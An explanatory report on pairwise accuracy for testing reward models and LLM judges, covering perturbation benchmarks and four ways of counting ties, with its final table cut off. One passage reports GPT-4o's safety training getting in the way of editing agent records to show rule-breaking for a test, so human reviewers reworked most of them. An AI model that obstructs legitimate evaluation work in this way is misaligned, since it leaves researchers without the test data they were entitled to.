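# Pairwise accuracy for testing reward models and LLM judges, and how to count ties

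## What is pairwise accuracy, and what does it test?

Pairwise accuracy measures how well an automatic scoring system tells better AI-written answers from worse ones. A tester takes a prompt with two answers, one known to be better, and has the system score both. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Researchers apply it mainly to reward models and LLM judges, whose scores are now used to train and rank language models.

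### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model is a model trained to give a prompt and a response a single number, higher for responses that people would prefer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of a text into one score, and train it on pairs: for each prompt, one response that a labeller chose and one that the labeller rejected. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

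P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt that tells it how to grade. It needs no special training, though some developers fine-tune models for the job. LLM judges and reward models are not sharply distinct. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) treat judges as a kind of generative reward model and expect the two fields to converge. This report uses "scorer" for both where the difference does not matter.

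The simplest use of a scorer is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers, the scorer scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also describes two uses in training. In rejection sampling, developers keep the top-scoring answers and train the model further on them. In reinforcement learning, the scorer rates the model's outputs during training, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. LLM judges also rank models against each other, because human evaluation is slow and expensive.

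All of these uses pass on the scorer's mistakes. If a scorer prefers a confident wrong answer to a plain right one, best-of-N returns the wrong answer, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give more answers like it. Language models make factual and logical errors when they answer questions, and Tan and colleagues see no reason to trust that they avoid such errors when they grade. Researchers therefore test scorers against labels they take to be correct, which is called meta-evaluation. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for scorers of AI agents that operate computers, gives around 90% accuracy on two-way verdicts as a common working threshold for a scorer used in training. The best judge on that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

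### Pointwise and pairwise judging

In pointwise judging, the scorer sees one response at a time and gives it a score. Most reward models work this way, and an LLM judge can too if the prompt asks for a rating, such as a number from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, both responses go into one prompt and the judge picks the better one. Lambert reproduces a well-known pairwise prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which lets the judge answer that the first assistant is better, the second is better, or they tie. Other setups have no tie option. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains judges that write out their reasoning and then pick response a or response b. The label is also a or b, and accuracy is how often the judge's pick matches it.

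Pointwise judging requires fewer judgments when there are many candidates. Sixteen answers need 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Pairwise judging lets the judge compare two answers directly, but their order can sway the verdict. Tan and colleagues therefore run every pair twice with the order swapped. A judge gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Two ties, or two contradictory verdicts, count as an error. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) only shuffles the responses before the judge sees them. There is no settled best practice. Malik and colleagues tried general language models both ways, rating answers singly and picking the best of four, and reported the better result for each model.

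Despite its name, pairwise accuracy can be measured without pairwise judging. A tester can collect a pointwise score for each response and then compare the two scores, as is normal for reward models.

### Why testers compare scores within a pair

No particular reward model score counts as good, so one can't simply check whether good answers get good scores. The training formula contains only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the model's predictions. The constant can even differ between prompts, because the two responses in a training pair always answer the same prompt. One could add 100 to all scores on one prompt and subtract 50 from all scores on another, and the training loss would stay the same. This kind of training therefore doesn't make scores on different prompts comparable.

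In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) compared the distributions of scores that several reward models gave to a common set of responses, and found that few were centred on zero. The width of the distribution also differs between models. Malik and colleagues converted the scores for each prompt into ranks before comparing how different reward models treat the same responses, because the raw scores were not comparable between models.

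Suppose a reward model scores two answers to an easy factual question, giving the better one 3.1 and the worse one 2.4. It also scores two attempts at a hard proof, giving the better one −5.0 and the worse one −7.2. A pass mark of zero would accept both answers and reject both proofs, even though the model ranks both pairs correctly.

An LLM judge may rate answers from 1 to 10, but its scores are hard to compare across prompts that differ in difficulty. A 5 for a partial proof may reflect better work than an 8 for a friendly greeting, so an average of such scores depends on both the difficulty of the prompts and the skill of the judge. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes most of the effect of difficulty.

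Annotators face a similar problem. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a very large set of labelled pairs with both human and LLM annotators. They had the annotators compare pairs because holding people and models to one shared standard was impractical, although they noted that pointwise scoring had proved more effective elsewhere.

### The test item and the sign of the difference

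A test item has three parts: a prompt x, a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻. The literature often calls the two responses "chosen" and "rejected". Write s(x, y) for the score that the scorer gives to response y. The quantity of interest is

d = s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻),

and pairwise accuracy uses only its sign, which is +1 if the better response scored higher, −1 if it scored lower and 0 if the scores are equal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the proportion of pairs for which the sign of the score difference matches the sign of the true difference in quality. If every pair in a test set has a known better answer, the true sign is always +1, and the scorer has to produce +1 as well. In pairwise judging there are no scores to subtract, and the verdict takes the place of the sign.

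Pairwise accuracy measures whether a scorer ranks the better answer higher, but not by how much, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. This loses little for best-of-N selection, which depends only on which answer scores highest. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, which also counts correct choices, and found a correlation of 0.87 between those scores and how well each model picked among 16 candidate answers on other tasks. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters because it affects how fast the language model learns. Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of language model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. This happens when the perfectly accurate one gives almost the same score to all the responses that the language model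 is likely to produce. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same interplay between accuracy and the size of the gaps.

### RewardBench and its scoring rule

The measure became standard through RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024 as the first benchmark for reward models. Until then, developers mostly tested a reward model on spare data from earlier preference collections. Annotators in those collections disagree so often that accuracy tops out between 60 and 70%. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a checkable reason for preferring one answer, such as a bug or a false statement, so that a good reward model ought to be right every time. They assembled 2,985 such pairs in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Of the reasoning pairs, 984 set correct code against a buggy version, and the two sometimes differ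 by only a token or two. (Damaging a good answer on purpose is now a common way to make test pairs; the next section describes how it works.)

The reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately. The pair counts as a win if the chosen response has the higher score, and accuracy is the percentage of wins. Random scoring gets 50%. In the original paper, the overall RewardBench score is a weighted average of the four sections and a fifth made of the older preference collections. The fifth section has half the weight of each of the others.

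Scores on *RewardBench* have risen considerably since its launch. Ai2's launch post ranked Starling-RM-34B first, and that model scores 81.4 in the paper. The best open model in the paper, ArmoRM, scores 89.0. By July 2025, Liu and colleagues reported 97.8 for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. ArmoRM scores 90.4 in their table, so a point or so of the rise may come from how each paper computes the total.

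The rise in RewardBench scores also overstates the progress. One reason is that training data can overlap with the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of one leading reward model had to remove 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts, though the retrained model still scored 93.1. Another reason is that gains on RewardBench often don't carry over to other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores climbed from about 80 to over 90, results on seven newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes didn't change. Researchers still use RewardBench, including Su and colleagues in October 2026, but a score in the nineties no longer distinguishes very well between good scorers.

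Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. In most of its sections, the scorer has to rank one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing yields 25%. Part of the drop comes from having to get all three comparisons right at once.

Pairwise accuracy therefore depends on both the scorer and the set of pairs, and readers need to know both to interpret a figure. Starling-RM-34B ordered 91.9% of one group of RewardBench's hard chat pairs correctly. In another group, where the rejected response is a well-written answer to a slightly different question, it ordered only 31.3% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In a table by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 86.7 on RewardBench but 59.8 on JudgeBench, whose wrong answers contain subtle errors in hard problems.

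### Wins, ties and losses

W is the number of pairs the scorer orders correctly, L is the number it orders wrongly, T is the number in which both responses get the same score, and N = W + L + T is the total. In the invented example below, an LLM judge rates each response from 1 to 10.

| Pair | Better response | Worse response | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | +3 | correct |
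| 2 | 7 | 6 | +1 | correct |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | +5 | correct |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 | tie |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | −2 | wrong |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | +1 | correct |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | +3 | correct |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | tie |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | −1 | wrong |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | +4 | correct |

So W = 6, T = 2, L = 2 and N = 10. The judge's accuracy depends on how the tester counts the two ties, pairs 4 and 8, because the definition "the share of pairs ordered correctly" doesn't cover pairs the judge left unordered. The accuracy is 60% if ties count as errors, 70% if they count as half right, and 75% (six out of eight) if the tester drops them.

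RewardBench's rule, read literally, gives 60%, since an equal score is not a higher one. RewardBench also gives 50% as the accuracy of random scoring, which assumes that ties never happen. Ties almost never happen with a reward model whose scores have many decimal places, but a judge that picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would tie on one pair in ten and get only 45% of pairs right.

Published work uses all three treatments. Tan and colleagues count a judge that ties in both orders as wrong, while Malik and colleagues give half a point when the correct answer shares the top rating with one other. *SESSE* (2026) describes a judge that chooses between responses by adding up votes for each, and reports its accuracy only on pairs where the votes are unequal. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the judge reached 82.0% with Gemini Flash Lite, which tied on 2.6% of pairs, and 66.3% with the smaller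 Qwen2-VL-7B, which tied on 21.3%. Counting ties as errors would lower these figures to about 80% and 52%.

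## How are perturbed variants made, and what should the scores do?

However ties are counted, pairwise accuracy means little unless the response labeled "better" in each pair really is better. Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Instead of relying on their preferences, a tester can take a good response, make a copy with one known change for the worse, and label the original as better. Because the tester knows what is wrong with each altered copy, they can also report separately how well a scorer catches false dates, spelling mistakes or broken calculations.

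### Degrading and quality-preserving edits

Suppose a user asks when people first landed on the Moon, and the response is "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969." Changing 1969 to 1959 makes the response false. This is a degrading perturbation, and the score should fall. Rewriting the sentence as "On 20 July 1969, Apollo 11 touched down on the Moon" changes the wording but keeps the facts. This is a quality-preserving perturbation, and the score should stay the same. In terms of the score s(x, y), the two requirements are

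s(x, damaged copy) < s(x, original)

s(x, reworded copy) = s(x, original).

A good test includes both harmless rewordings and edits that damage the response, because a scorer can do well on one kind for bad reasons. A judge that gives every response a 7 is perfectly stable under rewording but detects no damage. A judge that marks down any unfamiliar phrasing may detect most of the damage but also lower the scores of harmless paraphrases.

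### How FBI was built

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, applied this method to LLM judges in a benchmark called FBI. They started with 500 prompts covering long-form writing, factual questions, instruction following and reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo answered each prompt and then damaged its own answers, following separate instructions for each of 22 error categories. In long-form answers, it misspelt words or scrambled the order of events. In factual answers, it swapped names, changed numbers or removed a key fact. In reasoning answers, it introduced errors such as 2 + 3 = 6, or changed only the final result and left the working intact.

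Seventeen graduate students then checked the edits, using a tool that highlighted the differences between the two versions. They accepted an edit as damage only if they thought the edited answer deserved a lower score than the original. Edits that deserved no penalty went into a quality-preserving set. The researchers enlarged this set with paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked a sample of those. The benchmark has 2,400 edited answers, of which 1,884 are damaged and 516 are quality-preserving.

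For pointwise judging, Doddapaneni and colleagues report the percentage of cases in which the score did not change. This percentage should be low for damaged answers and high for quality-preserving ones. They count damage as detected only if the judge lowers the score, so they count a raised score as unchanged. For damaged answers, the reported percentage is therefore 100% minus the pairwise accuracy with ties counted as errors. For example, if 57% of cases are reported as unchanged, the judge's accuracy is 43%.

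The table gives the results for GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, as percentages of scores unchanged.

| Prompt | Long-form damage | Factual damage | Instruction damage | Reasoning damage | Quality-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, score only | 73 | 67 | 71 | 22 | 83 |
| Plain, with explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| Rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |

With the plain prompt that asks for an explanation, GPT-4-Turbo missed 57% of the damage to long-form answers. With a grading rubric, it missed 85%, including all 71 answers with a scrambled order of events. It did much better on reasoning, where calculation errors are easier to identify.

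The rubric seems to make the judge worse, but the last column complicates this. Harmless edits changed the score in 29% of cases with the plain prompt and in only 4% with the rubric. So under the plain prompt, the score of a damaged long-form answer was about one and a half times as likely to change as that of a harmless edit (43% against 29%). Under the rubric it was almost four times as likely (15% against 4%). The rubric judge changes its scores less often, but a change is better evidence that something is wrong. (The comparison is rough, because the quality-preserving set isn't limited to long-form answers.)

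Without a quality-preserving set, a judge that rarely gives full marks can seem good at detecting damage. In another version of the test, the judge scored the edited copy with the original as a reference answer, and a perfect 10 for a damaged copy counted as a miss. Llama-3-70B gave a 10 to at most 5% of the damaged answers in each of the four groups, but this was because it rarely gave a 10 at all. Only 13% of the harmless edits got one.

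Doddapaneni and colleagues also tested pairwise judging, where the judge could call both answers correct. On the 528 damaged long-form answers, GPT-4-Turbo with the simplest prompt picked the original 141 times and never picked the damaged copy. Most often, it failed to separate the two and called both correct (318 times). In the other 69 cases, its verdict changed with the order of the answers.

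### How much of this comes from the scale?

The rubric prompts in FBI used a scale from 1 to 3, and the plain prompts probably used one from 1 to 10. Doddapaneni and colleagues adapted the plain prompts from MT-Bench, where judges use that scale, and the reference prompt they took from MT-Bench has a top score of 10.

A coarse scale creates ties by itself. If a judge would give an answer 9 out of 10 and a copy with a spelling mistake 8, both would probably get a 3 on a three-point scale. The same rounding hides small random changes in score and slight reactions to a paraphrase. A coarse scale should therefore produce more ties for both damaging and harmless edits, which matches the pattern in the table.

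The researchers' rerun of the rubric prompt with a scale from 1 to 5 offers a partial check. The share of damaged long-form answers whose scores didn't change fell from 85% to 76%, which closes about a third of the gap to the plain prompt's 57%. For factual errors, the share fell from 73% to 69%, about a fifth of the corresponding gap. A ten-point rubric might have closed more. The published rerun covers only damaged answers, so it doesn't test whether the 96% stability on harmless edits would also have fallen.

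The scale can't be the only cause, though. The two plain prompts presumably share a scale, and they differ in whether the judge has to explain its score. Asking for an explanation still lowered the unchanged share from 73% to 57% for long-form damage, and from 83% to 71% for harmless edits. I think the scale's coarseness probably explains a substantial part of the rubric's effect, and what the prompt asks the judge to do explains the rest.

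### Results with current models

The judges tested in FBI date from 2024. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to test Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 as judges of work that involves images. Its benchmark, FOCUS, has more than 4,000 edited items. Some are text answers about a picture, with errors such as calling a dalmatian a labrador. Others are generated pictures, with errors such as a shadow that points towards the light.

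With a plain pointwise prompt, 32 to 44% of the damaged text answers and 46 to 55% of the damaged pictures kept their score, depending on the judge. These judges' scores were much less stable than GPT-4-Turbo's were in FBI. Only 43 to 50% of the harmless edits to text answers left the score unchanged. For one judge, which scored several aspects separately with a rubric for each, harmless edits changed the scores slightly more often than damage did.

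The judge may still be able to tell damage from a paraphrase. Khan and colleagues count any change in score, up or down, and damage may lower scores while paraphrases move them in both directions. The share of scores that fell would be more informative. Scoring several aspects also makes a change more likely, because a case counts as unchanged only if every relevant aspect keeps its score.

Pairwise judging worked better on damaged answers. The judges failed to pick the original in only 12 to 23% of the text pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, but it had also written both the original text answers and their damaged versions, which may have helped it. Pairwise judging was worse on harmless edits, because the judges usually picked a winner even when the two answers were equally good.

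### Separating the effect of an edit from noise

If a judge changes its score after a harmless edit, the edit may not be the cause, because LLM judges can give identical text different scores on two runs. FBI and FOCUS reduced this randomness through the models' settings, but a tester can also measure it by scoring the unedited text more than once.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at RAND that includes such copies. The tool also rewrites responses so that the correct verdict flips, changes their layout, paraphrases them, and makes them longer or shorter. Each test measures the share of items on which the judge gives the expected score. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with about ten items per test.

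They conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do. On school essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrases on average, but to only 35%, 53% and 40% of the essays in the three layout tests. However, the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of the unedited copies, so the layout tests show little or no extra harm. It's also hard to see why the judges would match the expected score more often on paraphrases than on unedited copies, except by chance. With ten items, one essay changes a judge's result by ten percentage points.

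The order was reversed on FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety with mostly yes-or-no verdicts. Judges scored 83% on unedited copies, 73 to 83% on the layout tests, and 58% on paraphrases. When the tool rewrote responses so that the verdict should flip, the judges were right only half the time.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) also measures the noise first, by scoring each unedited item several times, and then compares the edited versions with that baseline. The tool can edit the user's request, the response, the judge's instructions or the rubric. Each edit has a stated expectation, either that the verdict stays the same or that it moves in a given direction. A separate model checks edits that need a judgment about meaning.

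The table shows results, in percent, on two benchmarks. In MT-Bench, judges score conversations from 1 to 10, and in GSM8K, they mark answers to school math problems as right or wrong. Each range covers two runs, one with edits written by Qwen 3.8 Max and the other with edits written by Kimi K3.

| Judge | MT-Bench: changed on repeat | MT-Bench: changed by harmless edit | MT-Bench: damage detected | GSM8K: damage detected |
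|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3–3.2 | 5.7–6.0 | 62.9–65.4 | 41.1–54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0–5.3 | 11.7–12.2 | 65.4–68.9 | 48.6–67.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1–0.5 | 2.4–2.8 | 47.4–53.0 | 9.2–10.0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna missed more than a third of the deliberate errors on MT-Bench. On GSM8K it judged at least 96% of the unedited answers correctly but caught only about half of the deliberate errors, so high accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice such errors. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, was the most stable on MT-Bench but the worst at finding errors, much like the judge that gives everything a 7.

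The rules for the MT-Bench scores are lenient. A harmless edit may move the score by up to one point without counting as a change, while any fall after a damaging edit counts as a detection. A chance drop in a judge's average score from 8 to 7.5 would therefore count as a detection if the edit was damaging, but not as an error if it was harmless.

The detection rate also depends on which model made the damaging edits. Switching from one editing model to the other changed the rate by 7.5 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for the response to harmless edits.

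### Editing both responses at once

Harmless edits are seldom perfectly harmless. Putting a response in quotation marks leaves its meaning alone, but a reader might fairly find it a little worse. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, avoid the problem by making the same kind of edit to both responses in a RewardBench pair. With a prime marking the edited versions, they require that

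s(x′, y′⁺) > s(x′, y′⁻) exactly when s(x, y⁺) > s(x, y⁻).

Both scores may fall, as long as their order survives. The result is the drop in pairwise accuracy after the edit.

Some of the benchmark's 28 edits are mild, such as paraphrasing, typos or spaces around punctuation marks. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the faulty one. Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench, seven of which give numerical scores. Among those seven, the model with the best accuracy on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits.

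They also trained their own reward model in the standard way. Averaged over the edits, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat, from 70.6% to 54.1% on hard chat, and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the section. When they trained the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, the average drop on hard chat shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but accuracy on the original hard chat pairs also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%.

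The edits themselves may cause part of these drops. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. A paraphrase can accidentally correct the mistake that made a response the worse one. Deleting a random word, another of the 28 edits, can remove the "not" that made the better response right. In either case the original order no longer holds, and a scorer that judges the edited responses correctly is marked wrong.

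### When the constructed label is wrong

Wrong labels limit even a perfect scorer's accuracy. Suppose a share h of the "damaged" answers are as good as the originals and a share r are better. A perfect scorer gives both answers the same score in the first group and scores the edited copy higher in the second. If ties count as errors, its accuracy is 1 − h − r, which is 92% when h = 6% and r = 2%.

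Sometimes a perturbed variant lacks the intended error, or the error is impossible to see. Doddapaneni and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4-Turbo described an error correctly but never put it into the answer. Safety training can also interfere with making flawed variants. When Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o edit records of AI agents at work so that the agents broke a rule, human reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 results. The reviewers changed only 2 of 16 when the edits were towards good behaviour.

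An edit can also be visible but harmless. One kind of damage in FOCUS replaces a specific word with a general one, so "a woman in a Tesla" becomes "a woman in a vehicle". The new description is still true, and whether it deserves a lower score depends on what the user asked. Edits meant to preserve quality raise the same issue when they change the length. Dev and colleagues expect a longer or shorter version with the same facts to keep its score. In an example from Hassell and colleagues, however, the tool left out length changes because the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might have scored higher.

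Human checking doesn't settle all such cases. One FBI category adds incorrect assumptions about what the user wanted. With the most detailed pairwise prompt, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the damaged answer in 65 of these 81 pairs and the original in 2. In every other category it preferred the damaged answer at most twice. The judge may be biased toward answers that assume too much, or many of these answers may not be worse, so it makes sense to reread the pairs before concluding that the judge is wrong.

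Many edits change more than one thing. Removing a fact makes an answer shorter, and adding a false one makes it longer. A scorer that simply prefers long answers will get the first kind of pair right and the second kind wrong without checking any facts. Pairs not made by editing can have the same flaw. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%, so the scorer had been relying partly on the format, even though the labels were correct.

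The original may also be flawed. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked a quarter of their originals by hand and argue that the originals needn't be perfect, because the damaged copy only has to score lower. This holds as long as the new error adds to the old ones. But if the original gives 17 × 6 as 112, an edit meant to introduce a mistake could change the result to 102, which is correct. And if the original already has the lowest possible score, the damaged copy can't score lower. Hassell and colleagues leave such items out of their damage tests.

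On a yes-or-no scale, a slightly damaged answer can be worse than the original and still deserve a pass. The checking model in MAWILE only has to confirm that the edit introduced the intended damage, not that the damage should turn a pass into a fail. Some of the damage that judges "missed" on GSM8K may therefore have been too small to justify a different verdict.

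## How should a tie count when one answer is known to be better?

A scorer that gives a good answer and its damaged copy the same score has missed the damage, but it hasn't preferred the damaged copy either. If a scorer ties often, the way testers count such ties can move its accuracy by tens of percentage points. (Pairs whose answers are equally good need a different measure, since there a tie is the right result.)

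### Four counting rules

The table lists four ways to count a tie, with each one's formula and its result for the earlier ten-pair example (six right, two ties, two wrong). The last two columns show the results for two useless scorers. One gives every answer the same score, and the other ties on a share t of the pairs and guesses on the rest.

| Measure | A tie counts as | Formula | Ten-pair example | Always ties | Guesses, ties at rate t |
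|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | an error | W/N | 60% | 0% | (1 − t)/2 |
| Half-credit accuracy | half right | (W + T/2)/N | 70% | 50% | 1/2 |
| Decided-pair accuracy | nothing (left out) | W/(W + L) | 75% | undefined | 1/2 |
| Lenient accuracy | a success | (W + T)/N | 80% | 100% | (1 + t)/2 |

The guesser ties on tN pairs and splits the rest evenly between right and wrong, so W = L = (1 − t)N/2, which gives the last column. Only half-credit and decided-pair accuracy keep the chance level at 50% whatever the tie rate. But under decided-pair accuracy, a scorer that ties on every pair but one, and gets that one right, scores 100%.

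The testing procedure can create ties too. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the judge compares each pair twice with the order swapped, and the pair counts as a tie if the two verdicts disagree. A judge that tosses a coin each time will contradict itself on half of the pairs, so the chance level is 25% for strict accuracy and 75% for lenient. In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as errors instead. If the judge has no tie option, this leaves strict accuracy unchanged but lowers the coin-tossing judge's half-credit and decided-pair accuracy from 50% to 25%.

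### How the four results compare

Write a for decided-pair accuracy, W/(W + L), and t for the tie rate, T/N. The other three measures are then

strict = (1 − t)a

half-credit = (1 − t)a + t/2

lenient = (1 − t)a + t.

If a scorer has some ties and beats chance on the pairs it decides, so that a is above ½, the results always come in the same order:

strict < half-credit < decided-pair ≤ lenient.

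Half-credit accuracy counts each tied pair as half correct, so it is lower than decided-pair accuracy when the scorer does better than chance on the pairs it decides, and higher when the scorer does worse than chance. Decided-pair and lenient accuracy are equal only when the scorer makes no errors on the pairs it decides.

The half-credit formula can also be written as

half-credit − ½ = (1 − t)(a − ½).

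When ties get half credit, a tie rate of 20% cuts the scorer's lead over chance by a fifth. A scorer that ties on 80% of pairs and gets the rest right has an accuracy of 60%, the same as a scorer that never ties and gets 60% right. Only the tie rate distinguishes the two.

### Half credit as a coin flip

Suppose someone has to choose an answer from every pair and tosses a coin when the scores are equal. The ten-pair example has two ties. The coin gets both wrong a quarter of the time, for an accuracy of 60%, one right half of the time (70%), and both right a quarter of the time (80%). The average is 70%, the same as the half-credit accuracy. With T ties, the coin gets T/2 right on average, so half credit gives the average accuracy of coin tossing without the randomness of actual tosses.

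The choice between strict and half-credit accuracy matters even at a modest tie rate. In *IRPM* (2026), which introduces a way to train pointwise judges, the largest judge tied on 8.2% of pairs, so its half-credit accuracy is about four points higher than its strict accuracy.

Breaking ties at random can also raise strict accuracy without making the scorer any better at telling good answers from bad. A developer could add a tiny random number to every score, too small to reverse any pair that the scorer had already ordered. This would break all the ties and, on average, raise strict accuracy to the half-credit value. Of the four measures, only half-credit accuracy has an expected value that this trick can't change.

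### The area under the ROC curve

Half credit for ties is much older than LLM judges. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained it to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, using scans of 109 patients that one reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal).

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patients | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
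| Abnormal patients | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

Turning these ratings into diagnoses requires a threshold. If only a 5 counts as abnormal, the reader catches 33 of the 51 abnormal patients (65%) and wrongly flags 2 of the 58 normal ones (3%). If a 4 also counts, the reader catches 86% and wrongly flags 22%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share caught against the share wrongly flagged for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect reader and ½ for one who can't tell the groups apart.

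Hanley and McNeil showed that this area is also a pairwise accuracy. There are 58 × 51 = 2,958 ways to pair a normal patient with an abnormal one. The abnormal patient has the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the same rating in 310 and the lower rating in 161. Half credit for ties gives (2,487 + 155)/2,958 = 89.3%, which equals the area under the curve when straight lines join its points. On the same ratings, strict accuracy is 84.1%, decided-pair accuracy is 93.9% and lenient accuracy is 94.6%.

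When the threshold drops past a rating that both groups received, the share caught and the share wrongly flagged rise together, so the curve moves diagonally. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* illustrates these diagonal segments for models that predict where species live. Each diagonal halves a rectangle whose area is the share of pairs tied at that rating, so the area under the curve counts each tie as half a success. Including the whole rectangle would count ties as successes. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), which is about predicting loan defaults, defines both versions of the area and notes that they are equal only when there are no ties.

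In modern notation, as in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), AUC = P(higher) + ½P(equal). Software often computes AUC from ranks instead of comparing every pair. With ties, this works only if each tied item gets the average of the ranks the tied items occupy. If they all get the lowest of those ranks, the result is not the AUC.

Scoring ties as coin flips can also underrate a good scorer, as it may have done with the scans. Hanley and McNeil fitted a smooth curve to estimate what the reader would have achieved on a much finer scale, and the area under it was 91.1% instead of 89.3%. Reaching 91.1% would require ordering about two thirds of the 310 tied pairs correctly. If the fitted curve is right, the reader could tell many of these patients apart, but the five-point scale was too coarse to record the differences.

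### When pairwise accuracy is an AUC

Half-credit accuracy equals the AUC only if the tester compares everything in one group with everything in the other. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, did this for AI systems that review research papers. The systems write comments rather than scores, so the researchers tested whether weaker papers drew more comments. They grouped papers as stronger or weaker in four ways, based on citations, conference decisions, reviewers' scores and a mix of the three. Within each grouping, they compared every weaker paper with every stronger one and gave half credit when both drew the same number of comments. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, reached 83%.

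Equal counts are likely when a system makes few comments. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a single prompt, wrote about three comments per weaker paper. Its accuracy was 76% when the researchers counted all comments and 58% (95% confidence interval 53 to 62%) when they counted only major ones. The lower figure may reflect ties rather than wrong orderings, because if most papers drew no major comments, most pairs would tie and the interval would be narrow and close to 50%.

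A benchmark like RewardBench compares each better answer only with the worse answer to the same prompt. A single AUC computed on the pooled scores from all prompts would be a different number, because it also compares answers to different prompts. In the earlier example of two factual answers (3.1 and 2.4) and two proofs (−5.0 and −7.2), the reward model's pairwise accuracy is 100%, but the pooled AUC is only 75% because the better proof scored below the worse factual answer. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* draws the same distinction for models that score several classes, between an AUC for each class and one AUC for all the scores pooled.

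### IsoVRBench: eight changes to a video

The choice of rule matters most when scorers in the same table tie at very different rates. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) includes such a table. It tests nine reward models for AI-generated videos on 8,000 pairs, 1,000 made with each of eight controlled changes. In every pair, the original video should score higher.

For seven of the eight changes, human raters agreed with the intended order on at least 93% of the pairs they saw. The table describes each change and shows how often the raters agreed, along with the results for VisionReward, one of the reward models. Each change's tie rate, t, follows from the two published accuracies, since strict accuracy is (1 − t) times decided-pair accuracy. All results are percentages.

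| Change | How the worse video differs | Raters | VisionReward, strict | Tie rate | VisionReward, decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | six segments in a new order | 100 | 27.7 | 42 | 47.4 |
| Frame Hold | a few frames, each held until the next, so motion stutters | 93 | 31.7 | 44 | 56.9 |
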